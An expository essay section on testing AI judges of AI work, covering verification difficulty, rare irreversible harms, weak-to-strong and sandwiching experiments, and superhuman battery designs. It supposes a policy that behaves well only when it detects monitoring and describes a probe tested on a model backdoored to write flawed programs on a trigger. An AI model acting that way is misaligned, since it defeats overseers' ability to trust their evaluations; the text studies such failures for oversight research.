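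Whether judging is easier than doing depends on the task. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models checked the steps of their own solutions to difficult math problems, and their verdicts matched human annotators' more often than their steps were correct. A model that approved every step would match the annotators exactly as often as its steps were correct, so the result shows only that more than half of the steps a model rejected really were wrong. That is enough for the theorem not to apply, but it doesn't guarantee a large saving. For other tasks, *When Does Verification Pay Off* (2025) found that checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it. The paper connects this to an earlier finding that models could improve themselves on Sudoku but not on recalling facts.

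### Harms that leave no run of outcomes

Some failures are too serious to learn about by waiting for them to happen. If a company can accept a one-in-a-million risk of disaster per task, it would need about three million tasks without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the risk is that low. If the harm is irreversible, the first informative outcome is the disaster the company needed to prevent. The company could count near misses instead, but a judge that predicts those may still fail to predict disasters that come without warning.

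A policy might also behave well only when it detects monitoring. Every outcome the company observes would then be good, and a judge that approved everything would have a perfect record. More monitored tasks wouldn't help, because they aren't a random sample of the conditions the policy will face.

A developer could look for signs of trouble inside the model with a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity. Earlier researchers built one and tested it on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared in its instructions. It scored 99.3% on a scale where 50% is chance. Wen and colleagues adapted the probe to detect wrong programs from their own trained policy, and it did little better than guessing. As far as anyone knows, their policy wasn't hiding anything on purpose, but the result shows that a detector validated on planted failures can miss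 failures that arise in ordinary training.

### Extrapolating from checkable tasks

A company that can't check an AI system's strategy memos can still test its judge on math, code and forecasts. To rely on those results when judging memos, it has to assume that whatever makes the judge accurate on those tasks also works for memos.

Even when answers can be checked, a judge that works well on one task may not work well on another. The judges that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2025 helped most with instruction following and usually made results worse on code. *When Does Verification Pay Off* compared how accurately models solved tasks with how accurately they checked the solutions, and found that the tasks fell into two distinct groups. So how well models solve a task isn't enough to predict how well they can judge it.

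A developer can partly test the assumption by choosing a judge on math and code, predicting its accuracy on forecasts or laboratory results, and waiting for the outcomes. If the prediction is wrong, the developer has little reason to trust the judge on memos. If it is right, the result is only moderate evidence that the judge can be trusted on memos, because they lack the checkable answers that every task in the test had.

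*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) studies a more cautious arrangement, in which a weak verifier settles the clear cases and a stronger one checks the rest. This is much like Schultzberg's rule for product launches, and a laboratory could use it to decide which experiments to run. But the method requires a stronger verifier, so it can't be used for work that nobody can check.

### Scoring old problems

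A judge can also score past decisions whose results are now known. Dooskin's trial on 330 finished A/B tests worked this way, and the judge did only slightly better than chance.

The test assumes that the judge doesn't already know the outcomes. A model may have read about them in its training data, so a developer should compare its accuracy on outcomes from before and after the training data ends. If a judge is right about 75% of the earlier outcomes and 60% of the later ones, the lower figure is the better guide to its future accuracy. The past decisions also need to resemble future ones, but records usually omit the proposals that nobody funded.

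Past work may be a particularly poor guide to work that goes beyond it. Computer scientists had based many results on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so a judge that had learned to predict which earlier papers held up could easily have scored a refutation of it as a mistake.

### Weak reviewers and strong policies

Researchers can imitate the problem on tasks where they know the truth. In a weak-to-strong experiment, a weaker model labels examples and a stronger model learns from those labels. OpenAI researchers popularized the design in 2023 by using a model of about GPT-2's ability to supervise GPT-4. They measured how much of the gap the student closed:

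$$\frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy if trained on correct labels} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time, and the same student trained on correct labels is right 90% of the time, the student has closed half the gap between 60% and 90%.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) studies mathematically how a student can surpass its teacher. In its model, the teacher can only guess on the hardest examples, while the student's design allows it to get every example right. The teacher's guesses produce random errors, which do less harm in training than consistent errors like those in the training signals from Wen and colleagues' experiment.

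A sandwiching experiment uses a policy that is better at a task than its reviewers but worse than a group of experts. The reviewers judge the policy's work, perhaps with AI assistance, and the experts' answers show how often they were right. Wen and colleagues ran a similar test on long passages, in which the reviewers had limited time and answers from people without time limits were treated as correct. A developer could run such a test on an AI judge with stronger and stronger policies and measure how quickly the judge's accuracy falls.

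In *Variation in Verification*, weak verifiers helped about as much as strong ones when the answers came from strong models. Neither kind raised the success rate by more than about 0.1, so the result doesn't prove that weak reviewers are good enough.

Both designs assume that the gap between policy and reviewers in the experiment resembles the gap between a policy and the experts it surpasses. Experts may immediately recognize the mistakes of a policy that outperforms students, but a policy that outperforms experts may make different kinds of mistakes. An experiment with known answers can't include work that no person can judge correctly, unless the answers come from something like a proof checker or a physical measurement.

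### Claims about a judge of superhuman work

Suppose a policy designs batteries that no engineer fully understands, and an AI judge chooses which ones to build. The company builds the judge's choices and a random sample of the other designs, and an outside laboratory measures how much charge each battery holds. Without anyone having to understand the designs, these measurements can show whether the judge picks better batteries than chance and which of two judges picks better ones. The company can repeat the test whenever the policy changes.

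The same measurements can't show that the batteries will be safe after 15 years, or that the judge would detect a design that passes the laboratory's tests and fails later. They are also weak evidence about the judge's assessment of the company's research strategy.
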